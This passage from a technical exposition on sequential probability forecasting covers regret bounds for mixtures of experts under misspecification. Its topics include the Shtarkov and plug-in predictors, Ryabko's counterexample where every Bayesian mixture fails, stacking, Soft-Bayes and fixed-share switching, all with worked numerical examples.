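The average of this integral over all c between −b and b is at most √(2π/n)/(2b), whatever the weights. So the regret is at least ½ ln(n/2π) + ln 2b for at least one c. Under some source, every mixture of the normal experts therefore has an expected regret of about Γ_n or more, and Γ_n is half a nat above F_n.

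### A predictor that attains the lower value

Feder and Polyanskiy start from the Shtarkov predictor but compute it as if the experts had a variance slightly below 1. With variance 1 − 1/n, the densities are taller, which saves about half a nat over the n outcomes. They also penalize the spread of the outcomes around their average more heavily, which costs v/2 nats. The expected regret becomes

Γ_n − v/2 − ½ + v/2 = Γ_n − ½,

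up to a vanishing amount, and this is C_n for every v. With 100 outcomes, the adjustment only changes the variance from 1 to 0.99. They also extend the range of means slightly at both ends, to cover sources whose mean is near an edge.

The adjusted predictor can still fail when the source has heavy tails. In Feder and Polyanskiy's example, each outcome is 2bn with probability 1/(8b²n²), −2bn with the same probability, and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. With probability about 1/(4b²n), one of the n outcomes is nonzero and the average is 2b or −2b, which is outside the experts' range.

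The closest expert, at 0, does very badly on such a sequence. A predictor that could follow the average to 2b would beat that expert by about 2nb² nats. The Shtarkov predictor can follow the average only as far as the expert at b, so it gains about 1.5nb². Such a sequence has probability 1/(4b²n), so the missing 0.5nb² nats add 1/8 of a nat to the predictor's expected regret, however large n is. The Jeffreys mixture has the same problem. If the extremes are rarer and larger but the variance is the same, the excess grows from 1/8 towards 1/2, and expected regret approaches Γ_n.

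To protect against this, Feder and Polyanskiy mix in a second predictor with a small weight λ. It models deviations from the average as the normal experts do, but its density for the average covers the whole line and falls only exponentially with distance from zero. When an extreme outcome moves the average outside the range, this component recovers the missing gain. On ordinary data it adds about λ nats of loss. The actual variance in the main component is 1 − 1/n + β/n², where the constant β leaves a small margin for the remaining loss from rare extremes.

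Feder and Polyanskiy also claim that the same predictor keeps regret to Γ_n + o(1) on every sequence, but the reduced variance prevents this. If the outcomes average 0 and have a sample variance of 3, the main component's regret is about Γ_n + 1, and the second component has too little weight to offset the excess.

### Forecasting with a single estimated expert

Many forecasters skip the averaging and predict each outcome with the one expert that best fits the past data. This *plug-in* method is often much easier to compute than a mixture. With normal experts of variance 1, it forecasts the next outcome with a normal density centered on the average so far, ȳ. After t outcomes, its expected extra loss compared with the closest expert is half the average of (ȳ − μ)², or

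v/(2t).

These extra losses add up to about (v/2) ln n. Over 10,000 outcomes, counting from the second, the plug-in forecaster's expected regret is 1.2 nats if v = 0.25, 4.9 if v = 1 and 19.6 if v = 4.

The mixture with equal weights on all means uses the same center but a variance of 1 + 1/t. Its lower peak adds ½ ln(1 + 1/t) to the loss, but its greater width reduces the penalty for errors. The source's expected squared error around ȳ is v(1 + 1/t), and dividing by the forecast's variance leaves v, as for the closest expert. The expected extra loss is therefore ½ ln(1 + 1/t) for every v, which totals 4.6 nats over the same 10,000 outcomes. *Misspecified Universal Learning* (Vituri and Feder, 2026) cites a result by Mourtada that no forecaster can guarantee a smaller expected extra loss on the next outcome, even if one of the normal experts is true.

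This is consistent with the formula C_n + (1 − v)/2, because with a wide range of means the formula's dependence on v comes from the first outcome. The mixture's first density is nearly flat at 1/(2b), so its loss on that outcome hardly depends on v, while the closest expert's expected loss rises with v.

Grünwald and de Rooij prove that in one-parameter exponential families the plug-in method's expected regret is

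½ · (source variance / closest expert's variance) · ln n + O(1),

where O(1) stands for an amount that stays bounded. For the standard families they check, the source only needs a finite fourth moment. If a Poisson family faces a source that always produces the count 4, the plug-in forecaster finds the best expert after one outcome and loses nothing more. If the counts vary more than a Poisson distribution allows, the plug-in method does worse than a mixture by an amount that grows without limit. The coin family is an exception because independent draws of heads and tails from one distribution always match some coin.

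A better estimate doesn't solve the problem. *Prequential Plug-In Codes that Achieve Optimal Redundancy Rates* (Grünwald and Kotłowski, 2010) shows that for almost every mean of the source, no method that picks a single expert in each round can improve on the variance ratio. Exceptions are unavoidable because a forecaster who always picks the expert with mean 4 does perfectly when the source's mean is 4. The source's variance limits how accurately any method can estimate the mean, and the closest expert's variance determines how much loss each error causes. A forecaster can avoid this loss only by making forecasts outside the family.

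Their repair moves the forecasts slightly outside. After t outcomes, they multiply the estimated expert's density by

(1 + z²/(2t)) / (1 + 1/(2t)),

where z is the distance of the next outcome from the estimated mean, in that expert's standard deviations. The product is still a probability density because z² averages 1 under the estimated expert. After ten outcomes, the factor lowers the density at the center by about 5% and raises it by 38% at three standard deviations. On average, the factor changes the loss in round t by (1 − r)/(2t), where r is the variance ratio. Adding this to the plug-in cost of r/(2t) leaves 1/(2t), so expected regret grows like ½ ln n again.

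*Following the Flattened Leader* (Kotłowski, Grünwald and de Rooij) extends the repair to families with d parameters and to individual sequences. The repaired predictor's regret is at most (d/2) ln n plus a constant on every sequence of bounded outcomes whose average stays away from the edge of the parameter range. For independent draws whose first four moments are finite, the same growth rate holds with probability one, even if the outcomes are unbounded.

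The variance ratio also distorts comparisons between families, because the source rarely belongs to all of them. With mean 8, a geometric distribution has variance 72 and a Poisson distribution has variance 8. If the counts come from the Poisson distribution, the geometric family's plug-in regret is only (1/18) ln n, compared with ½ ln n for the Poisson family. If they come from the geometric distribution, the Poisson family's regret is 4.5 ln n. Both errors favor the geometric family. In simulations, Kotłowski and colleagues found this bias, and their repair removed most of it for Poisson data but left some for geometric data.

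### Why distant sources matter little

The normal family is not the only one for which F_n is close to C_n. Let Φ be the set of sources that the forecaster wants to guard against, including the experts' own distributions. Suppose nature draws a source from Φ at random, according to a distribution π. The minimax expected regret is then

max over π of [ I(source; Yⁿ) − n · (average divergence of the source from its closest expert) ].

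I(source; Yⁿ) is the *mutual information* between the source and the data, which here is the expected extra loss from not knowing which source generated the data. The second term is the closest expert's extra loss relative to the source. Feder and Polyanskiy prove that exactly one predictor is optimal if the minimax value is finite and every source in Φ has a finite divergence from the family. In this formula, the optimal predictor is a mixture of sources in Φ, some of which may lie outside the family.

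The benchmark is easy to beat when the source is far from every expert. Suppose the experts are coins with heads probabilities from 0.25 to 0.75, and the source is a coin with probability 0.9. Over 100 tosses, the closest expert loses 7.2 nats more than the source on average. A Jeffreys mixture over all coins loses only about 2.0 nats more than the source, so its expected regret is about −5.2. A source at 0.76 makes the benchmark harder to beat, because the closest expert then loses only 0.03 nats more than the source.

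Feder and Polyanskiy prove a formal version of this. Let C_n(Φ) be the minimax expected loss in excess of the source's own loss, and suppose C_n(Φ)/n tends to zero. Let ε be a margin that shrinks more slowly than C_n(Φ)/n, or not at all. Let Φ_ε contain the sources whose divergence from the closest expert is at most ε per outcome. With sources limited to Φ, the minimax expected regret lies between C_n and C_n(Φ_ε) + o(1).

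In the proof, nature's best π has a value of at least zero, because drawing only from the family already achieves that. The average divergence under π is therefore at most C_n(Φ)/n. If ε is 100 times that amount, at most 1% of π's weight can lie on sources beyond the margin, and removing them lowers the value by at most 0.057 nats.

In *Universal Batch Learning Under The Misspecification Setting* (2024), Vituri and Feder prove a similar result for forecasting only the next outcome, provided the corresponding one-step value for Φ tends to zero. They compute these values for coins in their 2026 paper, and the table gives them as multiples of 1/(2n).

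| Possible sources | Experts | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.871 | 0.980 |
| All coins | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.873 | 0.982 |
| Slightly wider range | Same wider range | 0.917 | 0.984 |
| All coins | All coins | 0.991 | 1.003 |

If any coin can be the source but the experts stay between 0.25 and 0.75, the value rises by only about 0.002. The value for the wider range is an approximate upper limit. That range extends the original by 0.077 at each end for n = 100 and by 0.027 for n = 1,000. Nature's best distribution over sources falls off quickly outside the experts' range.

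The theorem's condition on C_n(Φ) excludes the set of all distributions on the real line, so the result for normal experts needed its own proof, with protection against heavy tails. Its upper limit can also be far above C_n. In an example from Feder and Polyanskiy, each outcome is an infinite list of normal measurements. The experts differ only in the mean of the first measurement, and all their other means are zero, while the sources' other means can be slightly positive. C_n grows like ln n, but C_n(Φ_ε) grows like (ln n)² for any fixed ε.

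The minimax expected regret in this example is still C_n. All the experts make the same forecasts for the later measurements, so a forecaster who copies them incurs no regret on those measurements, however wrong the forecasts are. The example shows that the upper limit can be loose, but it does not show that misspecification increases the minimax regret.

Allowing sources outside a very large family can make the minimax expected regret infinite. Feder and Polyanskiy consider the family of all distributions over the counts 0, 1, 2 and so on with a mean of at most 1. C_n is finite and grows roughly like √n, but F_n and Γ_n are infinite. F_n remains infinite even if every source must have a finite divergence from the family, so no predictor can guarantee bounded expected regret against all such sources.

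## Families of experts for which every mixture fails

Large regret counts against mixtures only if every mixture has it and some other predictor does not. In *Things Bayes can't do* (2016), Ryabko constructed a family of experts for which this is true. Ryabko presented it again in 2019, with a proof that no such family exists when one of the experts generates the data. Both results assume finitely many possible outcomes. Ryabko uses base-2 logarithms, so losses here are in bits (one bit is 0.69 nats).

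### When an expert generates the data

For any family and any predictor Q, Ryabko proves that some mixture M of countably many experts satisfies

D(P_θ‖M) ≤ D(P_θ‖Q) + 8 log₂ n + O(log log n)

for every expert θ and every horizon n, where the divergences are over whole sequences. If an expert generates the data, the mixture's expected loss therefore exceeds Q's by at most a logarithmic amount. The family can be uncountable, and its experts' forecasts can depend on the past in any way. Ryabko (2016), in *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors*, had already proved the corresponding result for the limiting loss per outcome.

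The proof chooses experts one at a time. For each expert, it considers the sequences to which the expert gives about 2ᵃ times the probability that Q does. At each step, it chooses the expert whose sequences add the most Q-probability to those already covered. Q's probabilities sum to 1, so after N choices, no expert's uncovered sequences can have a total Q-probability above 1/N. Each expert gives its own uncovered sequences a probability of at most about 2ᵃ/N, so roughly n · 2ᵃ choices cover nearly everything. Spreading the weight over that many experts adds about a + log₂ n bits of loss, but the chosen experts give the covered sequences 2ᵃ times the probability that Q does, which removes a of those bits. Repeating this for every a and every horizon brings the total to 8 log₂ n.

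Over a million outcomes, 8 log₂ n is 159 bits, or 0.00016 bits per outcome. This is negligible if the total loss grows in proportion to n. For the coin family, however, a good mixture's total extra loss over a million tosses is only about ten bits, so the theorem adds little. It also does not help the forecaster find the weights, since the construction starts from Q. Ryabko (2018) says in *Finite-time optimality of Bayesian predictors* that a general method for constructing them may be the most important step still needed before applications.

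Some excess loss over Q is unavoidable. Suppose each expert predicts one binary sequence with certainty, and the family covers every sequence that is all 0s from some point on. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ sequences of length n that end in 1. Only experts whose last 1 comes in round n or later give these sequences any probability, and in any mixture the total weight of those experts tends to zero as n grows. The mixture therefore gives at least one of these sequences much less probability than a fair coin does, and its worst-case excess loss grows without limit, though possibly very slowly.

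### Ryabko's counterexample

The outcomes are 0, 1 and 2. Call an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s *typical* if its fraction of 1s approaches 0.11. (Ryabko allows any fraction below one half and also limits how slowly the fraction converges.) The family has one expert for each typical sequence x. As long as the data match x, expert x gives 1 a probability of 0.11 and 0 a probability of 0.89. After the first mismatch, it predicts 2 with certainty in every round. Expert x uses x only to determine when to switch to 2.

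Suppose the data follow a typical sequence x forever. Expert x loses 3.18 bits on each 1 and 0.17 bits on each 0, an average of 0.50 bits per outcome. Every other expert eventually assigns probability zero to an outcome that occurs, so its loss is infinite. A forecaster who always uses the biased coin does exactly as well as expert x.

That forecaster would do badly if the data turned to 2s, so Ryabko's predictor is an equal average of three distributions. One is the biased coin, another gives all three outcomes equal probabilities in every round, and the last spreads its weight over all sequences that end in endless 2s. On a typical sequence, the average gives the data at least a third of the probability that the coin gives them, so its regret never exceeds log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Its regret is also bounded if the data are all 2s from some round on.

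### Why a mixture loses twice as much

For a mixture of the experts, let W(xᵗ) be the total prior weight of those whose sequences begin with x₁, …, xₜ. Let c(xⁿ) be the biased coin's probability for the first n outcomes. The mixture's probability is

m(xⁿ) = c(xⁿ) · W(xⁿ⁻¹),

because experts whose sequences match the data through round n − 1 use the coin in all n rounds, and the others give the data probability zero. (Ryabko's proof has W(xⁿ), which does not affect the growth rate.)

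The mixture's loss is therefore log₂(1/c(xⁿ)) + log₂(1/W(xⁿ⁻¹)). The first term is the coin's uncertainty, which expert x's loss also includes. The second term comes from spreading weight over many experts, and it equals the mixture's regret. If the biased coin generates x, the second term averages 0.50(n − 1) bits plus the divergence of the coin's distribution from W. Divergence is never negative, so no choice of weights can bring this average below 0.50(n − 1). On average over typical sequences, a mixture loses at least about 1 bit per outcome, while Ryabko's predictor loses about 0.5. A forecaster who gives 0 and 1 equal probabilities also loses 1 bit per outcome.

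The best weights for this average match the coin's probabilities, so 11% of the remaining weight is on experts whose sequences have a 1 in the next position. When a 1 occurs, the other 89% of the weight is on experts that now predict 2. If the next outcome is 0, the mixture assigns it a probability of only 0.11 × 0.89 = 0.098, compared with the coin's 0.89, so the mixture's log loss is 3.18 bits higher than the coin's. After a 0, the extra loss is only 0.17 bits, but 0s are much more common. Shifting weight towards sequences with more 1s would reduce the loss after each 1 but increase it after each 0.

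Ryabko shows that the failure does not depend on infinite losses. Averaging each expert with the uniform distribution over the three outcomes makes all losses finite, but every mixture's regret still grows linearly.

The result is consistent with the first theorem because expert x gives very little probability to x itself. If the coin generated x and expert x generates the data, the first mismatch comes in about the fifth round on average, and the data are all 2s after that. The mixture with coin-like weights then has an expected extra loss of about 2.6 bits in total, however long the data continue. The same mixture does well if any of its experts is true and badly on sequences to which all of them give extremely low probability.

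### The Shtarkov predictor succeeds

Ryabko suggests that other general methods, including minimum description length, also fail on this family. The argument is that each expert already gives its sequence so little probability that there is no room for a further penalty. That argument holds for a two-part code, which must specify an expert, but not for the Shtarkov predictor.

For n outcomes, the highest probability any expert gives to a sequence of 0s and 1s is the coin's probability, and these probabilities add up to 1 over all such sequences. The only other possible sequences start with m outcomes that are each 0 or 1 and continue with only 2s. For each m from 1 to n − 1, their highest probabilities also add up to 1. The Shtarkov sum is therefore n, and the minimax regret is log₂ n bits. The table compares this with lower bounds on the regret of mixtures, in bits. The averages are over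 sequences from the biased coin.

| Outcomes | Shtarkov regret | Any mixture's average regret | Any mixture's largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | at least 4.5 | at least 9 |
| 100 | 6.6 | at least 49.5 | at least 99 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | at least 499 | at least 999 |

The last column follows from counting. The first n − 1 outcomes can form 2^(n−1) different strings of 0s and 1s, so at least one string has a weight of at most 2^(−(n−1)). Equal weights on the strings achieve this limit.

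On this family, the Shtarkov predictor is an equal average of n simple forecasters. Forecaster j uses the biased coin for j rounds and then predicts 2 with certainty. No mixture of the experts can reproduce any of these forecasters when n is at least two. Averaging therefore works well here if it is done over these forecasters rather than over the experts.

The predictor needs to know the horizon, but Ryabko (2020), in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors*, removes this requirement by averaging the Shtarkov predictors for all horizons, with weights proportional to 1/n². This adds about 2 log₂ n bits to the regret. For the counterexample, the total regret is at most 21 bits after 100 outcomes. Ryabko states the bound for sources in the family, but the underlying inequality holds for every sequence.

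### Countable and smooth families

If a family is countable, a mixture can give every expert a positive weight. Its regret against expert k, which has weight w_k, never exceeds log₂(1/w_k), so its regret per outcome against each expert tends to zero. Any family of the kind described in Ryabko's second theorem must therefore be uncountable.

Making the family of experts countable does not help at a fixed horizon. Suppose the forecaster keeps only the experts whose sequences eventually coincide with one typical sequence. There are countably many of them, so a mixture can have bounded regret against each one. But every finite string of 0s and 1s still begins one of their sequences, so all the numbers in the table stay the same. For any mixture, some of the constants log₂(1/w_k) are so large that the bound is useless until long after the horizon.

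Smooth families with a finite number d of parameters avoid the problem because experts with similar parameters make similar forecasts. Under the usual conditions, the total weight of the experts that predict almost as well as the best one shrinks only like n^(−d/2). In Ryabko's family, this weight shrinks exponentially because two experts whose sequences differ in one round make completely different forecasts afterwards.

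Ryabko's book gives a more general condition. A mixture over a countable subset of the experts has vanishing regret per outcome if, for every expert and every ε above zero, some member of the subset has a loss within ε per outcome of that expert's loss in the long run on every sequence. Ryabko uses this to show that a single mixture works for all stationary processes with finite memory of any length, a family with infinitely many parameters in total.

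### Enlarging the family

Ryabko concludes that forecasters should make the family large enough to contain the source, even if the best achievable loss per outcome then stays above the source's own. If the family doesn't contain the source, every combination of its experts may be useless.

The advice works in the counterexample. Suppose the forecaster adds, for each typical sequence, an expert that predicts it with certainty. A mixture that weights these experts as the biased coin weights their sequences makes exactly the coin's forecasts and loses 0.50 bits per outcome. The new experts have no uncertainty of their own, so all of this loss comes from spreading the weight among them.

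For real problems, Ryabko suggests letting the unknown aspects of the process be arbitrary. One example is a coin whose bias can change at any time, in up to 1% of rounds. Even if the coin only switches between always heads and always tails, the switches can form about 2^(0.08n) patterns in n rounds, so every predictor must lose at least 0.08 bits per outcome on some of them. Ryabko's formula gives only 0.04, apparently because it omits the bits needed to specify when the changes occur. A forecaster with this kind of loss can still do much better than one who always gives heads and tails equal probabilities.

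In a strict M-open problem, the forecaster does not assume any source distribution, so it is unclear what to add. A family of all possible sequences, each predicted with certainty, would cover every case. But every predictor is a mixture over that family, with each sequence weighted by the probability the predictor gives it, so the advice rules out no predictor. No choice of weights can guarantee a loss below 1 bit per binary outcome, because each outcome could be the one the forecaster considered less likely. To guarantee a smaller loss, the forecaster must assume that something about the data is predictable.

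The family in the counterexample does not need to contain the source for a mixture to do well. Adding one expert, the biased coin, gives some mixture vanishing regret per outcome, even if the source is a fixed sequence to which the coin gives almost no probability. A forecaster with an M-open problem can therefore add any predictor that might do well, whether or not it could be true.

Ryabko's book considers an intermediate assumption, under which the source may lie outside the family but at least one expert's extra loss per outcome relative to the source tends to zero. If a single predictor can achieve this on all such sources, some mixture of the experts can too. On the typical sequences of the counterexample, even the best expert keeps losing 0.50 bits per outcome, so the assumption fails.

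Vituri and Feder mix over an enlarged set of possible sources but still measure regret against the original family, so enlarging the set does not make the benchmark harder.

### Which families have a good mixture?

For some families, no predictor of any kind has vanishing regret per outcome. Ryabko's book proves this for the family of all stationary processes. For every binary sequence, the family includes an expert that gives each successive outcome a probability of 2/3, apart from an initial loss that does not depend on the horizon. That expert loses about 0.58 bits per outcome, but every predictor loses at least 1 bit per outcome on some binary sequence. But if a stationary process generates the data, a mixture's extra loss per outcome tends to zero.

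If each expert predicts a single sequence with certainty, a mixture works whenever any predictor does. Each expert then has finite loss only on its own sequence, so Ryabko's first theorem covers every case that matters. One such family, which contains all binary sequences with fewer than √n zeros in the first n outcomes for every n, is uncountable and fails the approximation condition. But a forecaster who gives 0 a probability of 1/(t + 1) in round t loses at most about √n log₂ n bits, and some mixture loses at most 8 log₂ n bits more, plus lower-order terms.

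No general criterion is known for when a good mixture exists. Ryabko listed the problem as open in 2020, and later research has mostly studied the best predictor of any kind. For example, Liu and colleagues derive the exact minimax regret without requiring the predictor to be a mixture of the experts.

In *On the Minimax Regret of Sequential Probability Assignment via Square-Root Entropy*, Jia, Polyanskiy and Rakhlin (2025) bound the minimax regret using the number of representative forecasters needed to approximate all the experts. They measure closeness by the square roots of the forecast probabilities, and an expert's representative can differ from one data sequence to another. In Ryabko's family, the n forecasters that use the coin for j rounds and then predict 2 represent every expert exactly. The bound is therefore log₂ n, up to constants and further logarithmic factors. This correctly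 implies that a good predictor exists, but it does not show that every mixture of the experts fails.

The bound can also be too loose to be useful. In a renewal process, the waiting times between events are independent draws from one distribution. The minimax regret for these processes grows like √n, but Jia and colleagues show that the logarithm of the number of representatives grows at least in proportion to n.

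Vituri and Feder require the predictor to be a mixture of the original experts, even when the source lies outside the family. For coins and Markov chains, they find that the minimax expected regret is then only a fixed amount higher than when an expert is true. Their analysis mainly covers smooth parametric families, where experts have close neighbors, and it does not settle the question for families like Ryabko's.

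## The best single expert and the best combination of experts

Regret compares a predictor with a single expert, which is a poor standard if every expert forecasts badly but a simple combination of them forecasts well. Losses are in bits unless otherwise stated.

### Two experts who are both wrong

Suppose one expert always gives heads a probability of 0.2, another always gives it 0.8, and the tosses alternate between heads and tails. Each expert loses 0.32 bits on the outcome it favors and 2.32 bits on the other, an average of 1.32 bits per toss. A forecaster who averages the two forecasts always gives heads 0.5 and loses 1 bit per toss. Over 100 tosses, each expert loses 132.2 bits and the averaging forecaster loses 100.

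The Bayesian mixture with equal weights also starts at 0.5. The first head gives the expert at 0.8 four-fifths of the weight and raises the forecast to 0.68, just before a tail. The tail makes the weights equal again, and the cycle repeats. The mixture loses 1 bit on each head and 1.64 on each tail, so after any even number of tosses its total loss equals each expert's. Other prior weights give the same total, because both experts have then assigned the sequence the same probability, and their weighted average is that probability too.

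The Shtarkov predictor cannot beat the best expert either, because its regret is never negative. For these two experts and 100 tosses, its regret is almost exactly 1 bit, so its total loss is 133.2 bits.

The mixture and the half-and-half forecast both average the experts, but in a different order. For weights w_k and a_k, they give the whole sequence the probabilities

mixture: Σ_k w_k Π_t p_k(y_t), fixed combination: Π_t Σ_k a_k p_k(y_t).

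The mixture averages the probabilities that the experts assign to the whole sequence, so its own probability for the sequence can never exceed the best expert's. The fixed combination averages the experts' forecasts in each round, which lets one expert's good forecast offset another's bad one. It can therefore assign the sequence a higher probability than any single expert does.

### Why the weights settle on one expert

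Alternating tosses keep the weights moving back and forth, but on most data the weight settles on a single expert. Each head multiplies the weight of the expert at 0.8, relative to the other, by four, and each tail divides it by four. If the coin lands heads with probability 0.6, heads lead by about 20 after 100 tosses, and the expert at 0.8 has about a trillion times the other's weight. From then on the mixture loses an average of 1.12 bits per toss, as that expert does. A fixed combination with two-thirds of the weight on 0.8 and one-third on 0.2 forecasts 0.6 and loses an average of 0.97 bits per toss, or about 150 bits less over 1,000 tosses.

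The same thing happens whenever the experts' average losses differ, because the difference in cumulative loss grows in proportion to n and the ratio of the weights is exponential in that difference. Bayes' rule compares the experts' individual losses and doesn't account for whether two experts' errors cancel.

The weights can become lopsided even when neither expert is better. Grünwald and van Ommen's *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) uses the same two experts with a fair coin, which is equally far from both. After 100 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails differ by at least ten with probability 0.37, and when they do, one expert has at least a million times the other's weight. Someone who read the weights as probabilities of truth would be almost certain that this expert was true, though it is no better than the other.

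Misspecification also makes the weight shift more slowly toward the better expert when there is one. With the 0.6 coin, there is still a 10% chance that the expert at 0.8 has no more weight than the other after 50 tosses. If that expert were true, the chance would be about two in a million.

### Stacking: choosing weights by held-out forecasts

*Stacking* chooses the weights for a fixed combination directly, by how well the combination would have forecast data that the experts had not seen. In its log-loss form, it finds the non-negative weights, adding up to 1, that maximize

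(1/n) Σ_i ln Σ_k w_k p_k(y_i | y₋ᵢ),

where y₋ᵢ is the data set without outcome i. Each expert here may be a whole model with its own parameters, which the analyst refits with one outcome removed. Without that step, flexible models would get too much weight for fitting outcomes they had already seen. The coin experts have nothing to fit, so stacking simply picks the combination with the lowest loss on the record. On alternating tosses, it gives each expert half the weight.

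Stacking began in the 1990s as a way to combine point forecasts. In 2013 Clyde and Iversen gave it a Bayesian interpretation, in which the analyst chooses the weights to maximize the combination's expected score under a true model that nobody can write down. The average score on held-out data stands in for that expectation. Le and Clarke, in *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016), prove that this substitution works as n grows, so stacking is asymptotically the Bayes decision in M-complete problems. They do not extend the result to M-open problems, where there is no distribution under which the average could converge.

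*Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* extends stacking to full predictive densities and compares it with Bayesian weights in a simple experiment. The data are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and variance 1. The eight experts, which have equal prior weights, are normal distributions with variance 1 and means 1, 2, …, 8. The sample size runs from 3 to 200. For each size, the researchers average the scores over 500 simulations, with 200 new outcomes to forecast. Stacking has the better log score except at extremely small sample sizes.

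In large samples, the Bayesian weights concentrate on the expert with mean 3, which loses 0.080 nats per outcome more than the source. Stacking puts about 62% of the weight on that expert and 38% on the one with mean 4, and loses only 0.011 nats per outcome more than the source. It cannot match the source exactly, because no weighted average of the experts' densities is a normal density centered on 3.4. The Bayesian weights converge slowly enough that after 200 outcomes, there is still an 8% chance that the expert with mean 4 has more weight than the one with mean 3.

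In another test with 15 outcomes, the researchers added more and more copies of the expert with mean 4. Each copy has its own prior weight, so the Bayesian forecast moved towards 4 and got worse. If the outcomes average 3.4, the expert with mean 3 has 4.5 times the weight of one copy, so five copies together outweigh it. Stacking was unaffected apart from numerical noise, because copies do not change which combinations are available.

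These advantages depend on the held-out data resembling future data. Stacking has no guarantee that holds for every sequence, and it can fail completely when used one round at a time. For example, if one expert is always certain of heads and the other of tails, stacking gives the first expert all the weight after a single head, and a tail on the next toss causes an infinite loss. Stacking does well in milder cases: a forecaster who restacked the experts at 0.2 and 0.8 before each of the 100 alternating tosses would lose 104.3 bits.

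The weights are also unstable when data are scarce. The same researchers found their held-out scores unreliable with fewer than about five observations per parameter. Exact scores require refitting every model n times, so they approximate most of the refits from a single fit.

Stacking is not always the best way to combine point forecasts either. Clarke and colleagues argue from simulations that a weighted median of the models' forecasts generally does better in M-complete problems, though the advantage disappears as problems approach M-open. They also cite Clyde's observation that good combinations in M-open problems may need negative weights, or weights that do not add up to 1. With the two coin experts, for example, weights of 7/6 and −1/6 produce a forecast of 0.9, which ordinary stacking cannot reach.

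### Competing with the best fixed combination

A forecaster who wants a guarantee for every sequence can use the best fixed combination as the benchmark. The most direct method treats every combination as an expert and mixes over all of them. The combinations of the coins at 0.2 and 0.8 are all the coins between them, so this is an ordinary mixture over a smooth one-parameter family. With uniform weights, it loses 102.3 bits on the 100 alternating tosses. With N experts there are N − 1 free weights, and regret against the best combination typically grows like ((N − 1)/2) ln n nats.

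The difficulty is computation, since each forecast requires an integral over N − 1 dimensions. Orseau, Lattimore and Legg (2019), in *Soft-Bayes*, give a method that only takes time proportional to N in each round. If m is the probability the forecaster gave to the latest outcome and p_i the probability expert i gave to it, the new weight is

w_i · (1 − η + η p_i/m).

The new weight is 1 − η times the old weight plus η times the weight Bayes' rule would give. Setting η = 1 gives the Bayesian mixture. A small η keeps the weights from concentrating on one expert. It also limits how much weight an expert loses for a single mistake, because an expert that gave the outcome probability zero still keeps a share 1 − η of its weight.

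With η chosen for the horizon, regret against the best fixed combination is at most

2√(nN ln N) + ln N

nats on every sequence. For two experts and 100 tosses, the recommended η is 0.056, and the method loses 101.5 bits on the alternating sequence. The guarantee is much weaker than that. The table shows losses above the half-and-half forecast on alternating tosses, in bits.

| Tosses | Mixture of the two experts | Mixture over all combinations | Soft-Bayes guarantee |
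|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32 | 2.3 | at most 35 |
| 1,000 | 322 | 3.9 | at most 108 |
| 10,000 | 3,219 | 5.6 | at most 341 |

At 100 tosses, the Soft-Bayes guarantee allows a larger loss than the ordinary mixture incurs. The guarantee becomes useful only at longer horizons, where it is well below the mixture's loss because it grows with the square root of the number of tosses rather than linearly.

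Some earlier methods are as fast but have no such protection. One of them, exponentiated gradient, multiplies each weight by exp(η p_i/m). When an expert with almost no weight suddenly forecasts well, p_i/m is very large, and that expert gets nearly all the weight in one round. Orseau and colleagues construct a sequence for two experts on which this method's regret grows almost in proportion to n for any learning rate. Under Soft-Bayes, a weight can rise by at most η per round.

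Slower learning is a disadvantage when one expert is much better than the rest. Soft-Bayes behaves like a Bayesian mixture of modified experts, each of which forecasts (1 − η)m + ηp_i, a blend of the forecaster's own prediction m and expert i's prediction p_i. Applying the mixture's usual bound to these experts, and using the concavity of the logarithm, gives regret of at most (1/η) ln(1/w_i) against expert i. For two equally weighted experts and η = 0.056, this bound is 18 bits, compared with 1 bit for the ordinary Bayesian mixture. The forecaster also needs to know the horizon to choose η, although Orseau and colleagues give a version that avoids this by lowering η over time and moving the weights slightly back towards their starting values in each round.

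### Switching between experts

A fixed combination is a poor benchmark when different experts are good at different times. If 50 heads are followed by 50 tails, the half-and-half forecast still loses 100 bits, but switching from the expert at 0.8 to the one at 0.2 after the heads end loses only about 32.

A Bayesian mixture can compete with such a plan if it averages over sequences of experts. In *fixed share*, a method that Herbster and Warmuth published in 1998, the forecaster updates the weights by Bayes' rule and then moves a share s of each expert's weight to the others. This is the same as a mixture over all possible schedules, with a prior probability s of switching in each round. Regret against a schedule with k switches is at most

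ln N + k ln((N − 1)/s) + (n − 1 − k) ln(1/(1 − s))

nats, on every sequence. Each switch costs ln((N − 1)/s), and each round without one costs ln(1/(1 − s)). With two experts and s = 0.01, that is 6.6 bits per switch and 0.014 bits per other round.

The choice of s matters a great deal. The losses below are in bits, over 100 tosses.

| Predictor | Alternating tosses | 50 heads, then 50 tails |
|---|---|---|
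| Bayesian mixture | 132 | 132 |
| Shtarkov predictor | 133 | 133 |
| Half-and-half forecast | 100 | 100 |
| Fixed share, s = 0.01 | 132 | 41 |
| Fixed share, s = 0.99 | 35 | 132 |

With s = 0.5, fixed share makes the weights equal before every toss, so it becomes the half-and-half forecast. A low s suits sequences with long runs, while a high s suits constant alternation. A forecaster who doesn't know which to expect can mix over several values of s. Compared with using a single value that has prior weight v, this adds at most ln(1/v) nats to the total loss.

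*Catching up Faster by Switching Sooner* (van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij, 2012) applies switching to a common situation in which a simple model forecasts better while data are scarce and a complex one forecasts better later. Suppose the complex model's loss is 40 bits higher over the first 100 outcomes and then 0.1 bits lower on each later outcome. A mixture that starts with equal weights needs another 400 outcomes before the two models have equal weight again. A switching forecaster incurs an extra loss once, for the switch, and follows the better model much sooner.

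### When poor experts produce good forecasts

Bayesian weights can also concentrate on individually bad experts while the mixture forecasts well. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) show this in the shorter journal version of their paper, using a simulated linear regression. The outcome Y depends on four predictors, each with coefficient 0.1, and 46 others are irrelevant. For each p from 0 to 50, one model uses the first p predictors and assumes constant noise variance.

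In half of the observations, chosen by a coin toss, the predictors and the outcome are all zero. In the other half, the noise variance is 1/20. Every expert's noise model is therefore wrong, but the family still contains the correct regression function. The expert closest to the source uses the right four predictors and a noise variance of 1/40, the average over the two halves.

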